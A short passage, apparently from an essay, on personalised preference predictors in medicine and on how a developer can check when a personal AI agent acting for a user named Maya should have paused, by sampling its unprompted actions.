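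Some researchers want to build a more personal predictor of a patient's preferences from the patient's own writing and records. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if those records reveal what the patient wanted, doctors can read them directly, and if they don't, the predictor will fall back on what similar people want. The first half of this objection is weaker for a personal agent, which may take dozens of small actions a day that nobody has time to research. The second half applies fully, because an agent with no evidence about how Maya feels about a certain kind of message will answer based on what similar people want, even if the answer sounds personal.

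Earp and colleagues point out that nobody can know for sure whether a prediction matched what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. But Maya can say whether her agent was right, so its developer can keep testing it after the trial ends. Her answers to its questions cover only the cases where it stopped, so to find missed pauses, the developer also has to show her some of the actions it took alone. In the worked example, the agent acted alone 170 times and should have stopped in nine of those cases, so a random sample of 20 would contain about one missed pause.
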